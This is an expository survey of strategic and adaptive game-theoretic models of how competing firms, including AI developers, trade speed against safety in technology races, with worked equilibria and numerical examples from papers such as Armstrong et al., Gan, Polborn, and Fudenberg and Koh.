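# Strategic and adaptive models of how firms set safety spending in technology races

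## What the models predict and how to describe a race

A technology race is a contest in which finishing ahead of rivals brings a larger reward. When the technology is risky, each firm also has to decide how much money, staff and computing power to put into testing and safeguards, or how much delay to accept for safety. Economists, game theorists and organisation researchers have built models that predict this safety spending. The oldest models deal with patents and include no danger, while many recent ones deal with artificial intelligence (AI).

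The models fall roughly into two families, according to how firms make decisions. In a strategic model, each firm chooses its best action given correct expectations about its rivals. In an adaptive model, firms adjust their behaviour in response to past results, for example by copying a competitor that earns more, without working out the best strategy. These families are a way to sort a scattered literature, not separate schools of thought, and several models mix the two approaches. Some predictions give a level, such as the share of firms that develop safely at a given risk of disaster, while others give only a direction, such as whether safety spending falls when another rival enters.

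### Why safety spending depends on rivals

City buses are a small-scale example of the problem. Before 2007, most bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, earned a cut of each fare, roughly 10 to 20%, while drivers at two companies earned a fixed wage. Drivers on commission raced one another for passengers and paid freelance informants, called *sapos* ("frogs"), to tell them how long ago the previous bus had passed. *The War for the Fare* (Johnson, Reiley and Muñoz, 2015) compared similar routes under the two systems and found that commission pay shortened passengers' waits by 13% and raised accidents per kilometre by about 67%. In the earlier working paper by Johnson and colleagues, 63% of commission drivers surveyed said they "always" tried to pass the bus in front when two were travelling together. Pay may not explain the whole difference in accidents, because the firms and their routes also differed.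 The two wage-paying companies had recently won concessions for routes feeding metro stations (Johnson, 2004, *How do driver compensation schemes affect bus system performance?*).

Suppose two such buses share a street, and each driver can go carefully or fast. A payoff is what a player gets from a given combination of choices. Here it is a driver's fares minus the crash costs the driver expects. If both go carefully, they split the passengers. If only one speeds, that driver reaches each stop first and takes nearly everyone. If both speed, they split the passengers again but crash more often. A driver who expects the other to speed will speed too, because going carefully would lose almost all the fares. Both speeding is therefore an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing their own choice alone. An equilibrium need not be good for the players, and these two might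 well earn more if both slowed down.

A hazard is the rate at which a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. It can be measured over distance, as in accidents per kilometre, but models of firms usually measure it over time. At a constant hazard of 5% a year, a firm has a probability of e^(−0.5), or about 61%, of avoiding disaster for ten years. An externality is a cost or benefit to other people that does not enter the payoff of whoever caused it. When buses race, a pedestrian who is hit bears a negative externality, while passengers who board sooner enjoy a positive one.

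Firms depend on their rivals in much the same way. A firm loses little by delaying when no rival is close, but it may lose the whole prize when a rival is level. If a rival's accident would hurt everyone, a firm's own care also removes only part of the danger it faces, so that care is worth less to the firm. Companies acknowledge this dependence. In April 2025 the AI developer OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level even then. In July 2026 the Axios article *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported a growing view among American AI developers that progress may soon need to slow, and that no single lab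 is in a position to slow down alone. Such statements show that managers think about rivals, but they don't show how much spending changes in response. The models address that question.

### Patent races and the behavioural theory of the firm

The strategic family descends from the economics of patents. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, imagined a number of identical firms chasing one invention. Each firm makes a single investment x, which buys it a rate h(x) at which the invention arrives. At a rate of 0.2 a year, for example, the average wait is five years. The first firm to finish takes a reward that pays V a year for ever, and the others get nothing. Let a be the sum of the rivals' arrival rates, and r the interest rate at which the firm discounts later income. The firm then picks x to maximise

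V h(x) / [r (a + r + h(x))] − x.

Rivals affect this expression only through a. When a rises, the firm is less likely to finish first and the return on its next dollar changes, so its best investment depends on what it expects the others to invest. In equilibrium, those expectations are correct. In Loury's model, each firm spends less as the number of competitors grows, but the first invention arrives sooner because more firms are trying.

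These firms decide once and never react. Most early patent-race models likewise had firms commit in advance to a whole path of research spending. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) pointed this out and then built examples in which firms respond to a rival's progress. Christopher Harris and John Vickers studied the same kind of interaction as a race to a finishing line. In their *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (1985), two players compete for an indivisible prize. Their *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987) adds luck to the players' progress, and the leader makes the greater effort in that model.

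In patent races, the worst that can happen to a firm is losing its investment. Economists introduced danger into race models when they turned to AI. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms advance a technology, and their research creates a hazard that threatens both. Fudenberg and Koh single out this hazard as a difference from the patent literature.

Adaptive models have a different origin, in the work of Richard Cyert and James March at the Carnegie Institute of Technology. Cyert and March doubted the textbook assumption that firms maximise profit and already know everything they need. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) instead describes organisations that must work to gather information and that settle for results that are good enough. Such a firm judges success or failure against an aspiration level, which it sets from its own past results and those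 of comparable firms. When it falls short, it searches for something better, starting close to the symptom of the problem and to what it already does. It also dislikes uncertainty, and limits it by relying on standard procedures and short planning horizons.

Cyert and March's book contained a computer model of two competing firms with routines and adjustable aspirations. According to *Historical Roots of the A Behavioral Theory of the Firm Model*, it was arguably the first computational model to use organisational concepts within a substantial theory. Cyert and March were not writing about races or safety. Most adaptive models of AI races use evolutionary game theory, in which strategies with higher payoffs spread through a population by imitation. The best-known example is the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). Its firms compare their earnings with another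 firm's and tend to copy whoever earns more, rather than searching for improvements or setting aspirations.

### Choices in describing a race

A race model's predictions often depend more on how the race is described than on how the model is solved. The modeller first has to decide what a firm controls. Han and colleagues allow two actions at each step of development. A Safe firm pays a cost and moves at speed 1, while an Unsafe firm skips the cost and moves at a higher speed s. A model of this type can predict how many firms develop safely, but not whether a firm will raise safety spending from 5% of its budget to 10%. A model in which firms choose that share can predict this, but the modeller must then specify how quickly risk falls as spending rises. If firms choose a release date instead, their safety spending consists of delaying release, and they weigh further testing against the chance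 that a rival releases first.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from zero to one. Development costs nothing, and safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate g whatever the firms do. Firms therefore wait for safety rather than buy it, and their safety spending is the profit they forgo by going slower. Because they can choose intermediate speeds, they can pace development, which means holding capability to the rate at which safety advances. Models that let firms choose only Safe or Unsafe do not allow pacing.

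How the prize is divided determines how much a firm loses from a short delay. In Han and colleagues' race, the first firm to finish W development steps wins a prize B, which the two firms split if they tie. The firms also share a smaller income b from intermediate products at each step. The usual values are 10,000 for B and 4 for b. In a race of 100 steps, the prize is therefore worth 100 per step, against 4 from products, so a firm's payoff depends almost entirely on finishing first. In a race of a million steps, the prize is worth only 0.01 per step. Product income then dominates, speed matters little, and the firms can even end up more cautious than is good for them.

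In other models, the race has no finishing line and firms earn profit throughout. A firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model earns a running profit of e^(αA − βA′), where A is its own capability, A′ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. With α = 2 and β = 1, as in the paper's illustrations, two firms with a capability of 1 earn about 2.7 each. If one firm is at 1 and the other is still at 0, the leader earns about 7.4 and the other about 0.4, but the firm that is behind stays in business and can catch up.

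The modeller also has to specify whom a disaster hurts. Private risk is harm that falls only on the firm that caused it, and shared risk is harm that falls on every firm. Han and colleagues' basic model has private risk, since a setback wipes out the earnings of an Unsafe firm and leaves its rival untouched. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a single disaster permanently ends the profits of both firms. Private risk gives a firm a selfish reason to take care, regardless of its rivals. Shared risk weakens that reason because part of the benefit of care goes to a competitor. But each firm can also count on the other to fear the same disaster, which can support restraint by both.

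Han and colleagues tested how much the distinction matters by making a Safe firm lose a fraction of its earnings when its Unsafe rival has a disaster. In a race for a dominant prize, this made almost no difference, largely because the prize leaves a Safe firm that is losing to an Unsafe one with almost no earnings to lose. In their long races, where slower firms still earn money, sharing the risk made unsafe development more common. Neither Han and colleagues nor Fudenberg and Koh count harm to people outside the race, so a finding in either model that firms would be better off with more safety refers only to the firms' own earnings.

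Danger can come from building a technology or from having and using it. In Han and colleagues' model, it comes from building. The chance of a setback rises in proportion to the number of steps at which a firm skips safety, so a firm that skips safety at half the steps runs half the full risk. A firm that stops skipping safety stops adding to its risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard depends on existing capability. It is positive when the more advanced firm's capability exceeds a safety threshold and zero otherwise. Pausing leaves the firms exposed until safety catches up, because the capability is still there.

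If safety advances at speed g, a firm that starts at the threshold and races for a year at speed 1 ends up 1 − g ahead of safety, and it must pause for (1 − g)/g years to let safety catch up. That pause lasts one year if safety advances at half of racing speed, and nine years if it advances at a tenth. In a model where the danger comes from existing capability, late caution therefore achieves much less than early caution.

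A firm can respond to a rival's behaviour only if it can see it. In Loury's model, firms see nothing until someone wins. Han and colleagues include a conditional strategy that starts Safe and then repeats the rival's previous move, which works only if that move is visible. They also include some probability that customers learn a firm has cut corners and drop its product for that step. Fudenberg and Koh start from full visibility, then add a lag between when a firm builds a model internally and when it deploys it, which is when rivals first learn of it. A firm that secretly races while its rival paces gains a hidden lead of 1 − g for every year of lag. A firm deciding whether to slow down needs information about its rivals, much as the Santiago drivers thought information about the bus ahead worth paying for.

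### The reference race

A fair comparison of strategic and adaptive models needs a race simple enough for both. The model of Han and colleagues provides one. Its most convenient version is in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), which keeps only two strategies, Safe throughout and Unsafe throughout. The reference race is this version with two firms and a final prize so much larger than the other payoffs that the small terms for product income and the direct cost of safety can be dropped.

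Unsafe development is s times as fast as Safe development and suffers a setback with probability p, in which case the firm loses everything. Payoffs are averages per development step, and the unit is the prize divided by the number of steps a Safe firm needs. Two Safe firms tie and get 1/2 each. An Unsafe firm facing a Safe one takes the whole prize in a fraction 1/s of the time, so it earns s per step if it avoids a setback, and on average

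q = s(1 − p).

The number q is a payoff adjusted for speed and risk, not a probability, and it exceeds 1 when speed is high and risk is low. Two Unsafe firms tie and get q/2 each, while a Safe firm facing an Unsafe one gets nothing. The table shows what a firm earns for each pair of choices.

| The firm's choice | Rival is Safe | Rival is Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Unsafe | q | q/2 |

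Dropping the small terms barely changes the results. In the 100-step race above, with a safety cost of 1 per step, s = 1.5 and no detection, the full model gives two Safe firms 0.51 each instead of 0.50, and gives a Safe firm facing an Unsafe one 0.006 instead of 0. Safety spending in the reference race therefore acts only as a delay, so with s = 1.5 a Safe firm takes 50% longer to finish. That value is one of Han and colleagues' illustrations and isn't measured from any industry.

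Both firms prefer the all-Safe outcome to the all-Unsafe one when 1/2 is larger than q/2. That requires s(1 − p) < 1, or

p > 1 − 1/s.

Whether all-Safe is an equilibrium depends on another comparison, between what a firm gets by staying Safe against a Safe rival (1/2) and what it gets by switching alone (q). It stays if s(1 − p) < 1/2, or

p > 1 − 1/(2s).

With s = 1.5, the risk thresholds are 0.33 and 0.67. Between these values the firms face a prisoner's dilemma: each earns more by going Unsafe whatever the other does, but both end up with less than if both had stayed Safe. Below 0.33, the risk is low enough that both firms do better when both race, so their individual and joint interests agree. People outside the race, who bear the accidents but also get the technology sooner, might prefer a different threshold.

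| p | q | Both Safe | Unsafe against Safe | Both Unsafe | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.6 | all-Unsafe |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | all-Unsafe |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | all-Safe and all-Unsafe |

A smaller speed advantage lowers both thresholds, but the equilibrium threshold never falls below one half. If Unsafe development is only 1% faster, the firms prefer all-Safe once the risk passes about 1%, but each would still choose Unsafe until the risk passes 50%, because a firm with even a slight lead wins the entire prize. Adding rivals also widens the gap between the thresholds, by raising the equilibrium threshold. When N firms are all Safe, each gets 1/N, while a lone Unsafe firm still gets q, so all-Safe is an equilibrium only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(Ns). For five firms and s = 1.5, that threshold is 0.87, while the threshold for preferring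 all-Safe stays at 0.33.

The figure of 0.33 depends partly on averaging payoffs per step, which counts finishing sooner as a gain even when both firms finish together, as if each went straight on to another race. If firms cared about the size of the prize but not when they won it, q would equal 1 − p. They would then prefer all-Safe at any positive risk, and all-Safe would be an equilibrium at risks above one half.

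All-Unsafe is an equilibrium at every risk short of certain disaster. A firm facing an Unsafe rival gets q/2 by staying Unsafe and 0 by switching to Safe, and q/2 is positive whenever p is below 1. At p = 0.95, each firm earns less than 0.04, compared with the 0.5 each would earn if both were Safe, but neither gains by switching to Safe alone.

This conclusion depends on the zero in the table. A Safe firm gets nothing even if its Unsafe rival suffers a setback, though one might expect the Safe firm to take the prize in that case. If it does, and setbacks strike two Unsafe firms independently, a Safe firm facing an Unsafe one gets p and two Unsafe firms get s(1 − p²)/2 each. With s = 1.5, all-Unsafe then stops being an equilibrium once p passes about 0.54. The Safe firm could plausibly take the prize where a setback means a failed product or a ban. That is less plausible where a disaster would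 close the market for everyone, and the zero fits that case better.

With the zero in place, the reference race has a single equilibrium for every p below 0.67, and a strategic modeller can predict that both firms will be Unsafe. Above 0.67 there are two equilibria, one with both firms Safe and one with both Unsafe, because neither firm has a reason to change if it expects the other to keep doing the same. To predict which will occur, the modeller needs more information, such as the firms' history, their beliefs about each other, or a rule for how behaviour spreads. For instance, Han and colleagues' copying rule favours Safe only when p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or 0.78.

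## Solving races in which each firm chooses once

In the reference race each firm has only two options, so a small table of payoffs is enough to find the equilibria. When firms can choose any level of safety between none and full, the modeller looks at small changes. Suppose all firms start at the same level and one cuts its safety slightly. This raises its chance of winning but also makes a win more likely to end in disaster. At an equilibrium these two effects cancel out for every firm. The modeller then has to check that no firm would gain from a large change.

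### Capability, safety and enmity

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) applies this method to a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of n firms has a capability c, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, and the firm with the highest score builds the AI. That firm's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

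Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If the winner succeeds, each losing firm gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a firm doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Among companies, enmity is high when the winner takes the whole market and lower when several firms can profit. μ measures how much capability matters compared with caution. Going from no safety to full safety lowers a firm's score by one point, so if μ is well below 1, cutting safety is almost the only way to get ahead.

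Suppose first that every firm can see every capability, the two most capable firms differ by 0.2 in capability, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the runner-up could overtake by choosing just below 0.3. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.3, compared with 0.25 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to lower its safety to 0.4, at which point the runner-up no longer gains by overtaking. The runner-up would have to drop to 0.2 to win, giving it an expected payoff of 0.2, the same as it gets from staying second.

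In general, the winner's safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is the capability gap between the top two firms, up to a maximum of 1. In the example, the leader wins and the runner-up builds nothing, yet competition from the runner-up leaves a 60% risk of disaster. If the gap were 0.5 or more, the leader would choose full safety.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses this formula to study a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous profit. If each firm pledges half and values the recipients' gain as highly as its own, the pledge halves the effective enmity, and the leader's safety in the example rises from 0.4 to 0.8. If firms place no value on the recipients' gain, the pledge shrinks the rewards of winning and losing in the same proportion, and safety stays at 0.4.

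### What firms know about each other

Firms may know less than this. If no firm knows any capability, including its own, all of them choose the same safety level. A firm that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Each extra win is worth se, the difference between succeeding itself and watching a rival succeed. The cut also costs ε in the 1/n of cases in which the firm would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, or

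s = μ/(en),

again up to a maximum of 1. Safety falls as n rises because a firm benefits from its own care only when it wins, and it expects to win less often.

If each firm knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), so weaker firms take more risk. The table shows the risk of disaster these formulas imply in four cases.

| Firms | μ | Enmity | No firm knows any capability | Each knows its own | All know all |
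|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Going from two firms to five raises the risk in every case here except when firms know only their own capabilities and capability matters a great deal. With μ = 5 and enmity 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak firms take risks in that case, and a weak firm is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

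Throughout the model, the race is safest when firms know neither their own strength nor their rivals'. If firms know their own strength, also showing them their rivals' makes the race more dangerous in the table's first row and safer in the third. Firms that can see each other's strength act recklessly when they are close, while those that know only their own do so when they are weak, even if the rival is far behind.

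Armstrong and colleagues assume that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax this assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), which models two states racing for a military technology. They add a parameter m, called decisiveness, which determines how much a lead in score improves a state's odds of winning. At m = 6, a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning and a lead of 0.5 gives 95%. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety improves a state's odds more.

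Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information except when decisiveness (m) is high. In their worked example, with μ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9, private information becomes safer at m = 6. When m is infinite, so that the higher score always wins, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of about 49.5% in this example under both kinds of information. The warning against sharing information about capabilities therefore applies to a fairly narrow set of races, and even there the difference in risk may be small.

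The same article illustrates the model with historical cases. In one, the United States learned that it was narrowly behind when the Soviet Union publicly launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, and President Eisenhower made the American satellite programme a priority. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the evidence concerns how fast states moved rather than how much safety they gave up.

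Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both the winner's and the loser's work is dangerous. If neither state knows its own or its rival's capability, enmity is 1, and both contribute equally to the danger, each chooses half as much safety as when only the winner's choice matters. This is because each state's own care affects only half of the danger.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

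In these models safety lowers a firm's score but does not draw on a limited budget. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can match or exceed people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the risk of catastrophe but slows the firm down. When more firms share the same industry-wide pool of resources, a larger part of the pool goes to speed, so AGI tends to arrive sooner and is more dangerous.

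In a race among N equal firms, each firm loses (N − 1)/N of the time, and those are the races it might win with extra speed. If a firm's own safety work matters only when that firm wins, the work helps in just 1/N of races. The ratio of the two fractions is N − 1, so by this rough count the incentive to favour speed is four times as strong with five firms as with two.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, the firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. In an invented example, the prize is worth 10, each firm is equally likely to win it, and a catastrophe costs every firm 10 whether or not it took part. With two firms and a 10% risk of catastrophe, each expects 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5. With five firms and a 30% risk, each expects 0.7 × 2 − 3 = −1.6. All five would be better off if nobody built the technology. But a firm that withdraws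 alone gives up its chance of the prize and still faces the risk of catastrophe, so it expects −3 if that risk stays at 30%.

Dziuda explained the result in similar terms in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school. A catastrophe would also harm firms that stayed out, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This would explain why the head of a company might warn about AI and ask for regulation while still investing.

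The critical number of firms also matters for policies that restrict computing power or other inputs. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer. It also raises the risk when the number of firms is above the critical number, but lowers it when there are fewer firms, because they spend enough of the extra resources on safety. To predict how a limit on computing power would affect safety, we therefore need to estimate whether the industry is above or below the critical number. That number depends on quantities that nobody has measured, such as how much firms would lose in a catastrophe.

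*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) shows that the prospect of a worse catastrophe does not deter firms from deploying early. A catastrophe harms every firm whoever deploys first, so a firm expects the same loss whether it deploys now or waits, and the loss cancels out of its decision. The loss no longer cancels out if waiting makes the technology safer, because a firm that waits then faces a smaller risk.

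### How much speed comes from the contest

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI developers going through a takeoff period, which begins when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each firm devotes a constant share of its computing power to capability research. A smaller share delays the firm's arrival but can reduce risk, because safety knowledge has more time to build up before each new level of capability. A catastrophe at any firm destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, a firm that arrives earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

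Gan distinguishes two reasons why these firms go faster than they would under a common rule. The first is the hazard externality. A catastrophe would also destroy the rivals' value, but each firm counts only its own third of the expected damage that its extra speed does to the three firms. The second is the contest, in which a head start takes the prize away from rivals but adds nothing to the industry's total.

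To compare the two, Gan calculates how much a month of delay must reduce cumulative hazard, the total hazard over the takeoff, before a firm will accept the delay. Under a common rule that maximises the firms' joint value, a reduction of 0.0025 makes up for receiving the profits a month later. The hazard externality adds 0.005 to the required reduction, and the contest adds 0.075. Racing firms therefore refuse a month of delay unless it cuts cumulative hazard by about 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction required under the common rule.

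In Gan's main case, racing firms put half their computing power into capability research, finish the takeoff in 18 months and face a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under the common rule, capability research drops to 0.06% of computing power, the takeoff lasts 69 months and the probability falls to 6%. The research share has to fall this far because computing power in the model doubles every six months, so halving the share from 50% to 25% delays arrival by only about four months. The best rule that delays arrival by no more than a year leaves a 47% probability of catastrophe.

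The 18 months are an assumption. Gan took that figure, the 75% probability and the number of firms from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that based its numbers on its own judgement. Gan also assumed that racing firms use half their computing power for research, and set the strength of the contest to produce that share. Other assumptions include the prize's share of the industry's value (one half), the growth of computing power, and how the danger is divided between having a capable system and training a new one. The 69 months are a result of the model and depend on all of these inputs.

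The contest's measured effect depends on which of the two forces Gan removes first. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the hazard externality first lowers it to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the gap to the contest. The order matters because the two forces multiply. To give up any private gain from speed, including a better chance of the prize, a firm that counts a third of the damage requires three times as much hazard reduction as a firm that counts all of it.

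| | Assumed risk at full speed: 75% | Assumed risk at full speed: 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of catastrophe under the common rule | 6% | 4% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest if Gan removes it first | 91% | 69% |
| Part of the gap due to the contest if Gan removes it second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

At the lower assumed risk, the hazard externality accounts for the larger part on average. If the risk is below about 11.8%, firms don't stop at the assumed research share however strong the contest is, because the hazard externality and impatience alone push them past it. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5 to 10%. Those answers don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure, but they show how much the calibration depends on a disputed number.

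Gan's model fixes safety work at 5% of computing power in the main case, so it predicts how long firms delay, not how much computing power they give to safety. When Gan raises the safety share to 25% for every firm, racing firms increase their research share from 50% to 75%, which is all the computing power that remains. The probability of catastrophe falls to 54%, or to 4% if a common rule also limits research.

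### Why extra rivals can make firms more careful

Adding firms makes the race faster in Gan's main version too. Two firms put 11% of their computing power into research, three put in 50%, and four put in 95%. The probability of catastrophe rises from 53% to 75% to 81%. Gan does not divide a fixed pool of resources among the firms, so the result does not come from each firm having less.

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion a year before co-writing *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In this model, each firm chooses how loosely to restrict its technology, and looser restrictions make the technology stronger in the contest that follows. If any firm crosses an unknown threshold, every firm suffers the catastrophe, so the danger depends only on the least careful firm. A firm that is more careful than its least careful rival can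 loosen its restrictions to match that rival's without adding to the danger, so in equilibrium all firms choose equally loose restrictions.

A single developer would be safer than two, so competition still creates the danger. Beyond two, however, extra firms make the best equilibrium safer. In Polborn's example, the value of winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. If strength moderately improves a firm's chance of winning, the probability of catastrophe is about 6.7% with two firms and 4.5% with five. If strength matters much more, the probability is 42% with two firms and 32% with five.

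The sign reverses because a firm counts a different share of the danger from its own recklessness. In Polborn's equilibrium, all firms make the same choice. A firm that loosens safety slightly more than the others raises the danger for everyone, including itself, whether or not it would have won. The harm to the firm is nearly the same however many rivals it has. The gain from loosening is proportional to (N − 1)/N², which is 0.25 with two firms and 0.16 with five, because a slightly stronger technology is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

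Suppose instead that a firm's recklessness mattered only if that firm won, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model. The cost would then shrink in proportion to 1/N, and the ratio of gain to cost would be (N − 1)/N. This ratio rises from 0.5 with two firms to 0.8 with five, so extra firms would make the race more reckless even though the contest had not changed.

Gan's results also depend on how the firms' hazards add up. In the main version of the model, the industry's total hazard at a given research share is the same however many firms there are, so each firm's part shrinks as others enter. In a second version, each firm creates a constant amount of hazard at that share. The incentive to speed up then peaks at three firms and declines, much as in Polborn's model. Total risk still rises in all the cases Gan calculated, from one firm to five, because each entrant adds a new source of hazard.

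The effect of a new competitor therefore depends on whether the danger is shared by all projects or separate for each. Polborn's assumption suits a shared threshold, such as a level of capability at which any developer would lose control of its system. If each project can go wrong separately, a new one adds another possible source of disaster.

Polborn's result also assumes that the newcomer is no more reckless than the existing firms. The firm that values winning most determines how careful all of them can be. If two firms each value the prize at a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe, and a third firm that values it at three tenths enters, the probability in the moderate contest rises from 6.7% to about 15%. Maximum recklessness by every firm is also always an equilibrium, as with all-Unsafe in the reference race, so Polborn's prediction of more caution holds only if the firms settle on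 the best available equilibrium.

### Restraint by one firm

In all these models, firms choose at the same time and never revise their choices. No firm can slow down in the hope that others will follow, so the models may predict too little safety. One way to test this is to have one firm publicly commit to its choice before the others choose.

Suppose that in the two-firm model of Armstrong and colleagues, μ = 1, enmity is 1, and neither firm knows its own capability or its rival's. If the firms choose at the same time, both pick a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50%. If one firm instead commits to full safety first, its rival's best reply is to raise its own level to about 0.82, because it can take much more care and still win two times out of three. The risk of disaster then falls to about 12%.

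The committed firm's expected payoff also rises, from 0.25 to 0.33, because it wins less often but each win is safe. The promise is hard to keep, however, because once the rival has settled on a safety level of 0.82, the committed firm could raise its payoff to about 0.43 by dropping its own level to 0.70. A rival that expects this has no reason to choose a level as high as 0.82.

According to UChicago Harris, a credible commitment has a similar effect in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, where rivals slow down in response and all firms can end up better off. Gan's figures are less encouraging. When one of three firms cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% because they are still racing each other. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, a drop 27% as large as the one the common rule would achieve.

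A model in which each firm chooses once can represent a promise if one firm moves first and cannot reverse its choice. It cannot represent a firm that holds back only as long as its rivals do. This limitation matters less when rivals cannot observe a firm's safety level, or when the firm cannot easily change it later. Where firms can watch each other and adjust, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing and cautious pacing can both be equilibria at intermediate levels of hazard. A model with a single choice may find only the racing equilibrium.

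## Solving races in which firms watch and answer each other

When rivals can respond, a firm deciding whether to speed up has to weigh what it would gain before they respond against what it would lose afterwards. Suppose two firms play the reference race repeatedly, with a speed advantage of 1.5 and a 50% risk of a setback. Both start Safe, and each plans to go Unsafe for good as soon as the other does. A firm that switches first earns 0.75 instead of 0.5 in that round, a gain of 0.25. In every later round it earns 0.375 instead of 0.5, a loss of 0.125. Switching first therefore brings no net gain if the firms expect at least two more rounds on average.

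So both firms can stay Safe at a risk level where the only equilibrium of a single round is for both to be Unsafe. The threat to switch to Unsafe is credible because Unsafe is the best reply to an Unsafe rival. For the same reason, both firms being Unsafe in every round is also an equilibrium.

### Racing and pacing

The rounds of a real race differ because a firm that moves ahead keeps its lead. Fudenberg and Koh allow for this in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*. In their model, the safety threshold rises at rate g, and a firm's profit grows with its own capability at rate α and shrinks with its rival's at rate β.

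Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A racing firm always moves at full speed. A pacing firm adjusts its speed to the two firms' positions. If they are tied, it races up to the threshold, moves at speed g at the threshold, and pauses if it is slightly above. If it is behind, it races to catch up. If it is ahead, it picks the best moment to slow down and let the other firm catch up.

Suppose the firms are tied on the threshold and the hazard is constant above it. If both pace, their profits grow at rate g(α − β) and they face no danger. If both race, profits grow at the higher rate α − β, but the firms are exposed to the hazard. Racing together is therefore worth it for them only if the hazard is below

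(1 − g)(α − β).

A firm whose rival always races faces a different comparison. Slowing down helps only if the firm is ahead, because otherwise the rival's capability determines the danger. A leader on the threshold that slows to speed g for a while avoids the hazard during that time, but gives up growth in its own profit at rate (1 − g)α. It gains by slowing only if the hazard is above

(1 − g)α.

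The second cutoff is higher because a firm that races alone takes profit from its rival, while two firms that race together take profit from each other. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The table gives payoffs per unit of initial profit for a discount rate of 3, the rate Fudenberg and Koh use in their illustration.

| Hazard | Both race forever | Both pace forever | Which strategies are equilibria |
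|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing and pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | Pacing |

At a hazard of 0.3, no threat or promise can keep the firms pacing. Either firm can guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0.435 by racing, since a slower rival only raises that payoff. At a hazard of 1.5, a leader slows down even if its rival always races, so racing everywhere is no longer an equilibrium.

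Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do later. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the leader is on the threshold with a capability of 0.20, and its rival is at 0.10. If the leader races, it gets 0.345. If it slows to the speed of safety, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader then gets about 0.370 if the rival slows too, but only 0.340 if the rival keeps racing. It should slow down in the first case and race in the second, and either expectation can be correct.

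The hazard in that example grows with distance above the threshold. For such cases, Fudenberg and Koh define the effective hazard as the constant hazard that would make racing from the threshold equally valuable. The effective hazard in the example is 0.9, and the same two cutoffs apply to it.

The illustration's discount rate of 3 is far too high to be an annual rate. If firms discount the future by about 10% a year, one unit of time in the illustration lasts 30 years, and the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1 correspond to hazards of about 1.7% and 3.3% a year. These figures depend on the assumed profit growth and the speed of safety progress. If safety advanced at 0.9 of racing speed, the cutoffs would fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because firms would give up very little speed by pacing.

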